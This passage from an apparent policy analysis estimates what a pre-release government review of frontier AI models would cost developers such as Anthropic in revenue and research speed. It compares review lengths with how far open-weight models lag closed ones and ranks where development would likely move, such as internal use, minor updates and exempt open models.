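Lost revenue gives even a large company some reason to wait. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $184 million a day. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of text and data the models process. Delaying a new model would cost the company only part of this revenue, because customers could keep using the old one. If the new model would have raised revenue by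 10%, a 30-day delay would cost about $550 million, or 3% of the quarter's total. An 11.5-month delay would cost about $6.4 billion, and more if revenue kept growing.

Anthropic also made an operating loss that quarter, so it depends partly on investors to pay for future models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) concluded that the June withdrawal barely changed its central forecast of the company's value, but made very bad outcomes more likely until the government lifted the ban. Anthropic priced its stock market flotation in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast. Investors apparently tolerated a suspension of less than three weeks, but they might be less patient if every product had to wait a year before it could earn anything.

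The loss of user feedback is harder to quantify. Early access for selected partners replaces some of that feedback, but a few dozen companies will not try everything that millions of people would.

Even a small permanent slowdown in research can eventually set the public model back more than the review itself does. If the loss of revenue and feedback reduced progress by 10%, the model would fall a further 1.4 points behind each year. Within about ten months, that added gap would exceed the 1.2 points lost to a 30-day review.

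AI-assisted research could change the result in either direction. If a rule doesn't restrict internal use, a developer can use its unreleased model to help build the next one, which helps it maintain its rate of progress. Its staff would also be working with models well ahead of any that outsiders can examine. Under an 11.5-month review, that lead would be at least 13 points, and it would grow if the models sped up research.

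If the rule also covers internal use, staff have to work with older models during the review. If each new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, a one-month wait in a four-month cycle would reduce progress by only about 4%. A wait of 11.5 months would leave staff two or three models behind and cut their speed to between 58% and 69% of what it would have been. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that reviewing models before internal use need not slow research as much as stopping work altogether, provided that the review is quick.

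### How far behind open-weight models are

The delay also matters relative to how far behind the models that the rule leaves out are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

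If open-weight models stay exempt, they would become the best available once a review of closed models took longer than roughly the time by which open-weight models lag. With a 30-day review, approved closed models would still be about two months ahead of Kimi. With an 11.5-month review, they would be about eight months behind it, and customers who wanted the most capable model would have to use one that had not been reviewed.

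Other estimates put the limit later. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months and 8 index points since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests public scores overstate how well open models perform. Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the FDA's median review.

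A general index may also be the wrong measure for a security review. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. On that estimate, a review lasting a few months could temporarily keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, but delaying the closed model further would not protect anyone from that ability once an exempt model had it too.

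The comparison assumes that open-weight developers keep their current pace. Delaying closed models might slow these developers down if they learn from closed models after release, or speed them up if customers move to them and bring more money.

### Where the work would go

This ranking of the likely redirections is a judgement, and it assumes that the rule would cover the release of closed models and that review would take a few months.

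1. **Internal use.** This is the easiest route because a developer only has to do nothing. The company loses sales but keeps the research benefit, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating the idea.

2. **Minor modifications.** If updates get a lighter review, developers will present more of their work as updates, much as device makers stay close to a predicate. AI developers would give up less by doing so, because small steps add up quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under nine months through several numbered versions. None was more than four index points above the one before, but together they gained almost nine.

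3. **Exempt open models.** Here customers are more likely to move than the largest developers. Some customers are moving already, because of price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost, though Mozilla campaigns for open software. The exemption also looks fairly secure, since Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. This route would move up to second place if reviews lasted longer than the open-weight lag.

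4. **Larger firms.** The device evidence for this effect is strong, but frontier development is already in the hands of a few rich companies, so there is less left to concentrate. It would matter most for a challenger. According to the Smith School of Business, the extra wait for a novel device used up 16% to 21% of the time its maker could expect to have the market to itself. AI leads are much shorter. From December 2025 to June 2026, each record on Epoch's index lasted only four to eight weeks. If a newcomer's review took 30 days longer than an experienced rival's, it could lose most of its lead before it sold anything.

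5. **Other countries.** Makers of high-risk devices mostly launched abroad first. They could do so because the FDA controls sales in the United States, wherever the maker is based. The American government has shown that it can restrict an American developer's models worldwide, so launching in London first would not help. Moving the whole company would mean giving up data centres and many of its staff. The ranking would change for a country that regulated only local sales, as Europe does with devices. Developers could simply release there last.
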